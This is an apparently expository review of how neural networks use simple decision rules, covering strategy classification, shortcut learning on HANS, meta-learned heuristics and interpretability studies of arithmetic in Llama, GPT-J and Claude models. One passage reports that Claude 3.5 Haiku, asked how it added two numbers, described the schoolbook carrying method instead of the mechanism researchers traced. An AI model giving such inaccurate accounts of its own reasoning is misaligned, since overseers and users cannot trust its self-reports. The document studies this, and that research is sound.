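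These results show that asking for reasoning made some models decline to answer less often, but they don't show that extra cues made the models' judgements worse. A model that answered every such question with "cannot be determined" would have scored 100%, and the study included no matching forecasts or questions about invented things that did have an answer. Most of the drop came from asking for any reasoning, and going from three steps to fifteen lowered accuracy by only another 2.1 points.

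Some questions may have been answerable. One in the pilot study defined an invented type of sequence by an inequality and asked whether the sequence 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on was of that type. The sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, but Bogdan counted "cannot be determined" as the correct answer.

### Shortcuts as rules fitted to an environment

Gigerenzer and Brighton judge a heuristic by how well it suits its environment. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) apply this idea to shortcuts. They compare a shortcut to a one-clever-cue heuristic, in which an animal decides by a single helpful cue, much as an outfielder relies on the angle of gaze. They argue that a network that recognises cows only on meadows is perfectly adapted if its task is to recognise cows on meadows. When it fails to recognise cows on beaches, they blame the researchers for giving it too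 little variety in training.

Fabi and Hagendorff argue this but do not test it. They are right that a shortcut, by definition, fails only when conditions change. But "environment" means something different in the two cases. Outfielders learn the rule in the kind of game where they will use it. The pneumonia network's environment was a mixture of images from two hospital systems with very different pneumonia rates. Fabi and Hagendorff describe the network as doing well on images from the same hospital, but the shortcut does not help within a single hospital, which is where doctors make diagnoses.

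A shortcut can also work poorly in the environment where it was learned. On noisy data built by Shah and colleagues, the networks relied on a simple but imperfect cue, so they made avoidable errors even on new examples of the same kind. Unlike take-the-best, which checks the most valid cue first, the networks relied on the cue that was easier to learn.

Heuristics also work best under different conditions from those that produce shortcuts. Fabi and Hagendorff write that heuristics help most when data are scarce and the world is changing. They cite a comparison in which a simple rule that relied on recent data predicted flu better than Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. Image networks, by contrast, learn shortcuts from large and fairly uniform collections of pictures, and the shortcuts fail when conditions change.

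The argument from variance may still partly apply, because a general preference for simple rules can help a network predict new data of the same kind. For this reason, Fabi and Hagendorff regard several standard training methods as unrecognised heuristics, including stopping training early and randomly switching off parts of the network. But these methods usually limit how closely a network fits its data without removing any particular cue, so they are closer to the intermediate priors that did best in Parpart's tests than to take-the-best.

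Take-the-best also has a fallback that many shortcuts lack. If neither town has a football team, the rule checks for a university next. The ResNet that Jacobsen and colleagues trained on digits with a telltale pixel had no fallback, because it had learned too little about the digits to classify them without the pixel. It is closer to a one-clever-cue heuristic, which also has no second cue. However, an outfielder using such a heuristic can usually see the ball, while the pixel may be missing from new images.

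## Testing whether a network decides by a simple rule

A network that picks the larger of two towns might follow take-the-best, tallying or a weighted-additive rule. All three give the same answer for many pairs. Psychologists tell such rules apart by strategy classification. They choose items on which the candidate rules disagree, allow each rule some rate of error, and calculate the probability of the observed choices under each rule.

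### Items on which the rules disagree

Suppose a network's choices match take-the-best on 90 of 100 ordinary pairs of towns. If tallying and take-the-best pick the same town in 85 of those pairs, a network that always tallied would match take-the-best at least 85 times. Only the other 15 pairs can separate the two rules, and the network may have matched take-the-best on just five of them.

*Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification* (Moshagen and Hilbig, 2011) discusses the recognition heuristic, the rule of judging a city one has heard of to be larger than an unfamiliar one. People's choices often match this rule more than 80% of the time. But people tend to follow it when the familiar city really is larger and depart from it when it is not, so they must also be using other knowledge, which the overall match rate doesn't reveal.

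Moshagen and Hilbig take a standard set of items from a 2003 study by Bröder and Schiffer. The set has four yes-or-no cues, numbered from most to least valid.

| Type of pair | First option has | Second option has | Take-the-best | Tallying | Weighted-additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cues 1, 2 and 3 | cues 2 and 4 | first | first | first |
| 2 | cue 1 | cues 2 and 3 | first | second | second |
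| 3 | cues 1, 2 and 3 | cues 2, 3 and 4 | first | guess | first |

Type 2 has the same pattern as the choice between a town with a football team and a town with a university and a station. Type 3 distinguishes tallying from the weighted-additive rule, because both options have three cues but the first option's cues are more valid.

Each rule also gets an error rate e, the probability that the network makes the opposite choice to the one the rule predicts. If the network follows the rule on k of n items, then:

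log-likelihood = k log(1 − e) + (n − k) log e

The researcher uses the error rate e that makes this number highest, up to a limit of one half. Suppose a network sees 20 pairs of type 2 and makes take-the-best's choice on 17 of them. The best value of e for take-the-best is 3/20, which gives 17 log 0.85 + 3 log 0.15, or about −8.5. Tallying predicts the opposite choice on every pair, so it matches the network on three. The limit sets its e to one half, which gives 20 log 0.5, or about −13.9. Take-the-best therefore makes the network's choices about 220 times as probable as tallying does.

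Without the limit, tallying could also score −8.5 with an error rate of 0.85, because on these pairs it would then make the same predictions as take-the-best with an error rate of 0.15. At the limit, tallying predicts the choices no better than a coin toss. The weighted-additive rule also scores −13.9 here, unless its weights are steep enough to reproduce take-the-best, and then no set of choices could distinguish the two.

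The error rate has to be the same for every type of pair. A network might follow take-the-best on every pair of types 1 and 3 but on only half the pairs of type 2, where the weaker cues outnumber the best one. With equal numbers of each type, it would match the rule 83% of the time, but all its errors would be on type 2, which suggests that it uses the weaker cues.

When the subjects are people, the error rate represents slips and tiredness. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same input, so its "errors" are inputs where the rule fails to describe its behavior, and the error rate measures how much the rule leaves out. Networks are also easier to study, because a researcher can test them on as many items as needed and read off the probability of each answer.

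### Word overlap in sentence pairs

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) used the same idea to test models of natural language inference, which decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis. It proposed three simple rules a model might use to answer "implied". The examples in the table are made up.

| Rule | Answer "implied" if the hypothesis | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
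|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The nurse was called by the pilot. | The nurse called the pilot. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The nurse beside the pilot sang. | The pilot sang. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the pilot slept, the nurse sang. | The pilot slept. |

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three work well on MNLI, a large training set for this task. Lexical overlap applies to 2,419 of its examples and gives the right answer for 2,158 of them (89%). The constituent rule is right in 1,004 of 1,062 cases (95%). A model may not learn to compare the sentences properly even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not,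 so a model could use a second shortcut to handle them.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly always right when the answer was "implied". When it was not, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT, one of the four and a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set.

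People found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors followed a different pattern from the networks' errors. Crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% of the time when it did not, so they do not seem to have relied on word overlap. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT's results also show why it matters whether the error rate is the same across templates. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, as lexical overlap predicts. But it scored 39% when the premise had two subjects joined by "and" and the hypothesis made one of them the object, and 49% on clauses that followed words such as "if". With 1,000 pairs per template, these differences are far too large to be chance variation around a single error rate. BERT behaved much as if it relied on lexical overlap, but the exceptions are evidence that word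 order had some influence.

Another limitation of HANS is that every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model that answered "implied" to any pair of short, simple sentences would get the same score as one that relied on overlap. Varying the overlap can distinguish the two. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Naik and colleagues that added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct answer. The study also found signs that models rely on overlap.

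BERT probably encoded the information it needed to do better. Other tests had found that it handles agreement between subjects and verbs well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the failure to the training data. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, a set about 8% of the size of MNLI, three of the four models did very well on HANS. The fourth, which ignores word order by design, still failed where order was essential.

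Retraining did not always replace a shortcut with the intended rule. In one version, the researchers left out passive premises that imply their hypothesis but kept similar premises that do not. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted type, perhaps because it had learned that passive premises never imply the hypothesis. On a separate set of sentences about comparisons, the added examples helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones.

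These results are for models from 2019. HANS has been public since then, so a newer language model may have seen its templates in training, which would make a high score as hard to interpret as BERT's score after retraining.

### Simple models that stand in for a network

Researchers can also build a simple model and measure how much of a network's behaviour it reproduces. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, the patch-based networks that Geirhos and colleagues used as a baseline. A BagNet using patches of 33 × 33 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

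Brendel and Bethge also report that BagNets resemble standard networks in the features they respond to, the errors they make and the way parts of an image interact. They suggest that standard networks beat older patch-counting methods mostly because they are better tuned, not because they decide differently. An object's patches and overall shape usually indicate the same label, so networks that rely on different cues could still have similar accuracy. Similar errors are better evidence of a shared strategy, because two equally accurate strategies can fail on different pictures. But on photographs repainted in random styles, a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures did far better than a BagNet with very small patches.

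Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier can account for. Let F be the network's answer, L the linear classifier's answer and Y the correct answer. Then:

performance explained = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The first term, I(F; Y), is the mutual information between the network's answer and the correct one, measured in bits. The second term is the number of bits the network's answer still adds about the correct answer once we know the linear classifier's answer. Dividing the result by I(F; Y) gives the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

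For example, suppose the network and the linear classifier are each right 75% of the time on a balanced yes-or-no task. Each one's answer gives about 0.19 bits of information about the correct answer. If the two always agree, the network's answer adds nothing to the classifier's, and the share is 1. If they make mistakes independently, the network's answer adds 0.14 bits, and the share is 0.24. The measure therefore needs a baseline, because a classifier whose mistakes are unrelated to the network's still appears to explain about a quarter of the network's performance just by being right equally often.

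In one task, networks had to separate the first five categories of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier explained 0.80 of that performance, while a random classifier equally informative about the labels explained 0.31. As training continued, the amount the linear classifier explained levelled off while the network kept improving. The network seems to have kept what it learned early and added to it, so the linear classifier describes the network much better early in training than at the end.

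Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.31 may come from how Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier. Several linear classifiers do equally well on this task, so the researchers searched for the one that best matched the network. They did not choose the random classifier this way.

A linear classifier is also simple in a different sense from take-the-best. It is a kind of weighted-additive rule that can give a weight to every pixel, so it need not ignore anything. A network that behaves like a linear classifier has a simple decision rule, but this alone is not evidence that it uses a heuristic as psychologists define it.

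### Networks that come to use one cue or equal weights

Researchers use HANS and the surrogate models to look for a rule that describes a trained network. Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, instead studied which conditions lead a network to adopt a simple rule.

The networks were trained on a long series of small decision problems. Each problem consisted of ten choices between two options, with feedback after every choice. The options had four cues that varied by degree and partly overlapped. The cues' weights were set at random for each problem and stayed the same throughout it. The outcomes were noisy enough that an ideal learner would be right 85% of the time on the tenth choice.

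The network was recurrent, meaning it carried a memory from one input to the next. Before each choice, it used this memory to estimate a weight for every cue, and a fixed formula then turned the weighted difference between the options into a probability. Training adjusted the network's parameters over a million batches of 32 problems. The parameters then stayed fixed, so the network could adapt to a new problem only through its memory. This approach is called meta-learning because training produces a procedure for learning.

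Training minimised:

prediction error + β × description length

The description length is the number of bits needed to store the network's parameters. When β is 0, the network can be as complicated as its design allows. A larger β limits it to fewer effective parameters. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) had applied a similar limit to choices between two slot machines.

Binz and colleagues created three versions of the problems. In one, the cues always appeared in order of importance, but a high value could count for or against an option. In another, high values always counted in favour, but the order was random. The third version provided neither kind of information. To describe the weights that the networks estimated, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

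G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

Here d is the number of cues and the w's are the absolute values of their weights. Equal weights give 0. With four cues, the maximum is 0.75, which occurs when one cue has all the weight.

| Information available | Weights in networks with a limit (β = 0.01) | People best described by the matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of importance | nearly all on one cue | 23 of 28 (single cue) |
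| Directions | nearly equal | 24 of 24 (equal weights) |
| Neither | anything from equal to one cue | 22 of 27 (the limited network) |

A likely explanation is that each simple rule reduces how much the network has to learn. If the cues' directions are known, giving every cue the same positive weight requires no learning. If only their order is known, equal weighting would require learning the directions of all four cues, while a one-cue rule requires learning only the direction of the first. If neither is known, no fixed pattern of weights works well, so the network has to estimate the weights from feedback.

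Without the limit on description length, networks leaned towards one cue or equal weights in the first few choices of a problem, when they had little feedback, but later used more varied weights. This fits Parpart and colleagues' argument that it is usually better to reduce the influence of weak evidence than to ignore it. A rule that discards information became the best option only when complexity was penalized.

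Binz and colleagues describe their networks as discovering heuristics, but every network had to output weights for a weighted sum. Both simple rules are special cases of such a sum. The networks could not have learned a rule that checks cues one at a time, as take-the-best does. This makes little difference when cues vary by degree, because the first cue almost always separates the options.

### How well the networks match people

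The people in the table were students who predicted the winners of an imaginary alien sports competition. Each completed 30 problems of ten choices. The researchers told them the order or directions of the cues in problems that included that information.

These results are unusual because the cues were free to look at. Earlier studies had mostly found single-cue decisions when people had to pay for information or retrieve it from memory. In the first experiment, the single-cue rule best described 23 of 28 students, even though all four cues were on the screen.

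The perfect result for equal weights needs some qualification. The students knew that high values were always good, but Binz and colleagues did not give this information to the main rival model, an ideal learner that weighs every cue. It had to learn four directions from feedback, while the equal-weights rule had to learn only one. A rival that started with positive weights would have been a stricter test. The limited network, which had learned in training that high values were always good, described 20 of the 24 students better than the equal-weights rule did, mainly because it predicted their good first choices.

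The third experiment used two cues. The researchers had first tried it with four, but the students were right only 57% of the time and just 14 of 23 did better than chance. In that version, the limited network best described nine students, and equal weights best described six. This makes it less certain that people weigh several cues when the problem is hard and they have no help.

People whose choices fitted a network with a tighter limit also tended to decide faster. The models were fitted only to choices, so the response times are some independent evidence that those people were deciding in a simpler way.

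In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with more realistic problems. They had the language model Claude 2 generate about 7,000 problems for each of the three conditions, with named cues and plausible values. They trained networks on these problems without limiting the networks' description length. On the tenth choice, the average Gini coefficient was 0.34 when the problems had ordered cues, 0.07 when they had known directions and 0.18 when they had neither.

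The paper interprets these numbers as one-reason decisions, equal weights and weighted sums. The description of equal weights fits, but that of one-reason decisions is doubtful. Weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.33 but give the best cue only half of the total weight. Four weights drawn at random, as Binz and colleagues drew theirs, average about 0.3. A network with a value of 0.34 therefore relied on some cues more than others, but its value is far from the 0.75 of a one-cue rule. We would expect this if networks drop cues altogether only when their complexity is limited.

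The new networks predicted human choices well. In the experiments without information about order or direction, they described more participants best than any other model did, an estimated 73% with two cues and 63% with four. These comparisons did not include the conditions in which people seem to use one cue or weight the cues equally, so they do not test the doubtful interpretation.

### Testing a language model's choices

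Language models can now run strategy classification. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that starts with two rival rules written as short programs. Language models design pairs of options on which the rules disagree, collect choices, rewrite the rule that predicted the choices less well, and repeat the cycle.

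To check the method, the researchers had AutoCog study choices generated by a known rule. When it started with two of the three rules take-the-best, tallying and weighted-additive, it could recover the third almost exactly. It still did well when coin tosses replaced half of the choices, but less well when they replaced three quarters. A rule that used only one cue took 20 cycles to find instead of five, perhaps because the language models favoured rules that are common in the psychological literature.

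In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), much the same team applied AutoCog to Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 adapted to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. AutoCog started with two rules, take-the-best and tallying, and ran 50 experiments on Centaur. The rules it ended with predicted Centaur's choices much better than either of the original two. One of the final rules checks cues in order of validity and stops at the first on which the options differ enough. If there is no such cue, it uses a weighted sum.

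The new rules also fit human data. On ten experiments with human participants, the better one had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. Rules that AutoCog had developed from those same ten experiments had an error of 0.018.

This is evidence that neither take-the-best nor tallying describes Centaur well. We can infer little from it about ordinary language models, because Centaur was trained specifically to choose as people do. Running the same experiments on an unmodified model would show whether its choices follow a similar mixture of rules.

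### Rules that can fit almost anything

Critics of strategy classification can object that a flexible enough rule will fit whatever a network does. AutoCog produced a good example from experiments with 250 people. It is a weighted-additive rule with one adjustable exponent:

weight of a cue = validityᵏ

When k is 0, all the weights are equal and the rule is tallying. When k is 1, it is an ordinary weighted-additive rule. When k is large, the most valid cue dominates and the rule agrees with take-the-best. In the two-town example, the validities are 0.9 for the team, 0.8 for the university and 0.7 for the station. When k is 3, the town with the university and the station scores higher, 0.86 to 0.73, but when k is 4, the town with the team scores higher, 0.656 to 0.650.

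Such a rule would fit the earlier network just as well as take-the-best does. It would fit equally well if the network had followed tallying on 17 of the 20 pairs. One reply is to penalise each adjustable number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this, and lower scores are better:

BIC = adjustable numbers × log(items) − 2 × log-likelihood

| Rule | Adjustable numbers | Log-likelihood | BIC |
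|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 1 (error rate) | −8.5 | 19.9 |
| Weights with an exponent | 2 (error rate and k) | −8.5 | 22.9 |
| Guessing | 0 | −13.9 | 27.7 |
| Tallying | 1 (error rate) | −13.9 | 30.7 |

Take-the-best ranks first, but the odds favouring it over the flexible rule are only about 4.5 to 1, so the penalty is a weak defence with so few items. The flexible rule is more useful for estimating k. If the estimate is high on every new set of items, the network behaves like take-the-best. If it varies between sets, no single value of k describes the network.

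Allowing for errors can also make a wrong rule appear to fit. Moshagen and Hilbig simulated people who chose the first option to reach three positive cues, a rule that was not among the candidates. On the standard items, this rule agrees with both take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule on types 1 and 3, and guesses on type 2. With 10% random errors added, each wrong rule had an average error rate of about 23%, below the usual 30% cut-off. Strategy classification assigned 43.2% of the simulated people to the weighted-additive rule and 41.8% to take-the-best, nearly always with apparent confidence.

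They propose testing each rule on its own before comparing it with others. A rule passes only if it predicts the proportion of choices for every type of pair, to within random variation. With this test, 95.5% of the simulated people correctly remained unclassified, and the true rule was rejected for only about 6–10% of people who had used one of the candidates. Binz and colleagues included guessing among their candidates, which guards against fitting a rule to random choices, but in their main results they rank the candidates against one another.

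A rule that passes a test may still be wrong. Moshagen and Hilbig give the example of the numbers 2, 4 and 8, which fit both "double the previous number" and "any three numbers". It helps to derive new predictions from the rule and test them. One of AutoCog's rules implied that people become less sensitive to differences between cue values as the values get higher, and the researchers confirmed this in a preregistered study with new participants.

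Networks allow a stricter test than people do because researchers can read their output probabilities. If a network uses take-the-best and stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, changing a later cue should leave the probabilities exactly the same. The probabilities should change if the network instead adds up all the cues with steeply decreasing weights. The test can therefore distinguish these two rules even when they make identical choices, and it needs no allowance for error when the network's output is deterministic.

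## Rules found inside language models that do arithmetic

Strategy classification looks for one rule that describes all of a network's choices, but a network could contain many small rules, no single one of which describes them all. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with such a collection of rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics".

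The study used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" to test four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the whole answer in one step. With numbers up to 300, it got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions right.

### Locating the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's output at a time with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed.

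Attention heads copy information between tokens. Few of them had much effect, but three were important for all four operations. One copies the first number to the final token, another copies the operator, and the third copies the second number. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token separately, then raise the score of the correct answer. A linear probe could read the answer at the final token from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

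To check that they had found the right components, the researchers replaced the activity of all the others with its average over many prompts. They then calculated:

faithfulness = (selected components − none) / (whole model − none)

Each term is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any token. Faithfulness averaged 0.96. A high value does not guarantee correct answers, because the value is still high when the correct answer scores slightly below another token.

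Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is a single number, which the network multiplies by a fixed list of weights for that neuron, its output vector:

layer output = sum over neurons of (activation × output vector)

Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to closely reproduce the model's arithmetic performance. The model used partly different neurons for different operations.

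### What single neurons respond to

The researchers plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers up to 300. Many of the plots had recognisable patterns, which they sorted into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | The neuron responds when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or the result lies in an interval | subtraction results from 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | a number or the result leaves a certain remainder | subtraction results divisible by 8 |
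| Digit pattern | a number or the result has certain digits | addition results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical numbers | both numbers are the same | subtracting a number from itself |
| Several results | the result is one of a few unrelated values | division results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Converting each neuron's output vector into scores for the number tokens shows that some neurons directly promote answers that fit their rule. For example, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 raises the scores of those numbers. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem often pass on information for later layers to use.

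A computer program matched neurons to rules. If a rule applied to 1,000 prompts, for example, the program checked how many of the 1,000 prompts that most activated the neuron fitted the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also considered how strongly they promoted the correct one. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match. Of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one rule.

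That figure is weaker evidence for broad rules than for narrow ones. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first number is even", and a slight preference could take it past 60%. For a rule about one remainder after division by 13, the overlap expected by chance is only about 8%. The program also compared each neuron with many rules, which made a chance match more likely.

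### One sum and four neurons

The paper gives four examples of addition neurons. Three of them should respond to 72 + 92 = 164 according to their listed rules, but the paper does not report testing this sum.

| Neuron | Responds to | Numbers it promotes most | Fits 72 + 92? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | numbers up to 100 | no clear pattern | yes |
| Layer 17 | numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 | mostly numbers ending in 2, such as 542 | yes |
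| Layer 31 | results with 6 as the tens digit, especially those ending in 64 | 164, 163, 464 | yes |
| Layer 31 | results from 240 to 300 | 254, 255, 253 | no |

The layer-17 neuron cannot contribute by promoting the answer, because 164 does not end in 2. But if both numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, their sum leaves remainder 4 and must end in 4 or 9, which later layers could use. The first layer-31 neuron promotes 164, but it also promotes 464, so other neurons must promote results of about the right size.

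Such partial rules can add up to one answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, another to every result with 6 as the tens digit, and a third to every result ending in 4. Then 164 gets three points, and no other number gets more than two. Without the first neuron, 164 would tie with 64, 264 and others, unless another rule, such as one for results from 100 to 200, broke the tie. This works like a weighted-additive rule with the neurons as cues.

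### Switching rules off

To test whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues set the activations of all neurons matching one rule to zero. They did this on 100 prompts to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not, all of which the model had originally answered correctly. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the prompts to which the rule applied. On those prompts, it fell by an average of 29% from a starting accuracy of 95%.

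The researchers give two reasons why accuracy did not fall further. Some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their rule, and every prompt also fits several other rules. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons selected from all the rules that fitted a given prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit.

The experiments are good evidence that the neurons help produce the answer, but they don't show how the model works it out. A neuron for results from 150 to 180 might add the two numbers roughly, or it might respond to a sum that an earlier layer already calculated. Switching it off would do similar damage in both cases.

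In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, so the model's mistakes did not come from a shortage of matching rules. But together those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly than the matching neurons did when the model answered correctly. The difference was small, so it may explain only some of the mistakes.

### When the rules appear in training

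The study also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons that followed rules in the final copy took on those rules gradually. In earlier copies, an average of 79% of the rule-following neurons' total contribution came from neurons that kept their rules until the end. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy.

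This is evidence against the idea that the model relied mainly on a different mechanism at first, which later faded away. The evidence doesn't cover training before step 23,000, when the model was still poor at arithmetic. Even the final Pythia model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right in the researchers' tests, so the bag of heuristics might develop differently in a model that is better at arithmetic.

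### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which means that a position on the period-10 circle, for example, repeats every ten numbers. The whole representation of a number a needs nine values:

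a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A model can then add two numbers by adding their angles, as on a clock. For 72 + 92, each number is two tenths of the way round the period-10 circle, so the sum is four tenths of the way round and ends in 4. On the period-100 circle, 72 hundredths of a turn plus 92 hundredths makes one full turn and 64 hundredths, so the sum ends in 64. The sum's position on the line distinguishes 164 from 64.

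To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in its prompt, then patched in either the original number's actual activity or a reconstruction of it from the nine values. At the best layer, the actual activity raised the original answer's score by 8.34 and the reconstruction raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard compression method with nine dimensions. Fitting the same formula to numbers in a shuffled order produced no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain its success.

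In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14–18 mostly build the representation of the sum, and those in layers 19–27 mostly convert it into an answer. Researchers suspect the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b), but they could not isolate that step.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against a failure to carry the one. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the off-by-10 errors to the conversion into an answer, because the model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. For 72 + 92, it would therefore give fairly high scores to 154 and 174 as well as to the correct answer, 164.

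### A rough estimate and an exact last digit

Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

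The model reuses the last-digit path in other settings, such as predicting when a volume of an academic journal was published. If the first volume came out in 1960, the model can predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the path helps determine the answer and that the model did not learn it only for written sums.

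The two paths resemble mechanisms in the other accounts. The rough path serves the same function as range neurons, or as the line and the largest circle, and the last-digit path serves the same function as the period-10 circle. We would expect GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 if it got the last digit right but the rough size wrong. However, some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't fit the circles, such as those that respond to numbers beginning with particular digits.

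### The same neurons in rules and circles

In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still called a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem. A month later, in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues linked single neurons to circular representations in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents months on a circle of 12 and could have moved six steps around it.

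When Feucht and colleagues copied activity from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. For questions the model had answered wrongly, such as which month comes 20 months after October, the copied activity produced the correct sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of cases. In these cases, the model seems to have calculated the sum correctly but failed to convert it into the right month.

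Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced accuracy only to 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster computes the sum's position on its own circle. Feucht and colleagues measured this for 18 + 4 = 22, using a question that asked for the time four hours after 18:00. On the period-5 circle, the neurons' outputs combined into an arrow pointing to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-2 neurons indicated an even number, and other clusters gave the positions on the larger circles.

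A circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all numbers up to 100 on its own, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on it. Circles with shorter periods seem to make the answer more precise. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons during month questions moved probability from the correct answer to neighbouring ones with the wrong parity.

The account is incomplete. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving its activity around the circles only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, acknowledges this gap. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training made the existing circles in layer 18 sharper. Sharper circles are consistent with the model relying on them, but are not by themselves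 evidence that it does.

### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is only about the level of description, since one account describes what a neuron responds to and the other describes what a group of such neurons calculates together. For example, the layer-17 neuron that responds to numbers with remainder 2 after division by 5 follows one of Nikankin's rules, but its response also repeats every five numbers, like that of a period-5 neuron.

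The studies also emphasise different layers. Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18 combines the two numbers into a sum, but the neurons Nikankin and colleagues identified are spread over the whole second half of the network. The neuron in layer 31 that responds to results ending in 64 therefore probably responds to a sum the model has already calculated and helps turn it into an answer, rather than helping with the addition. This inference assumes that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B work in much the same way.

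Other findings are harder to reconcile with the circle accounts. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 and a multiplication neuron for numbers divisible by 13, but those accounts don't include periods of 8 or 13. Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine values also did worse than standard compression when GPT-J multiplied numbers by 1.5. Even for addition, their formula fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models. They suggest that Llama may use additional methods, and cite the neurons found by Nikankin and colleagues as evidence.

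Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the rules form a system. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the rules now seem more systematic than Nikankin and colleagues suggest when they describe the model as combining unrelated rules in no particular order. The neurons in layer 18 divide the sum into related smaller problems, and the model uses these neurons for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain numbers.

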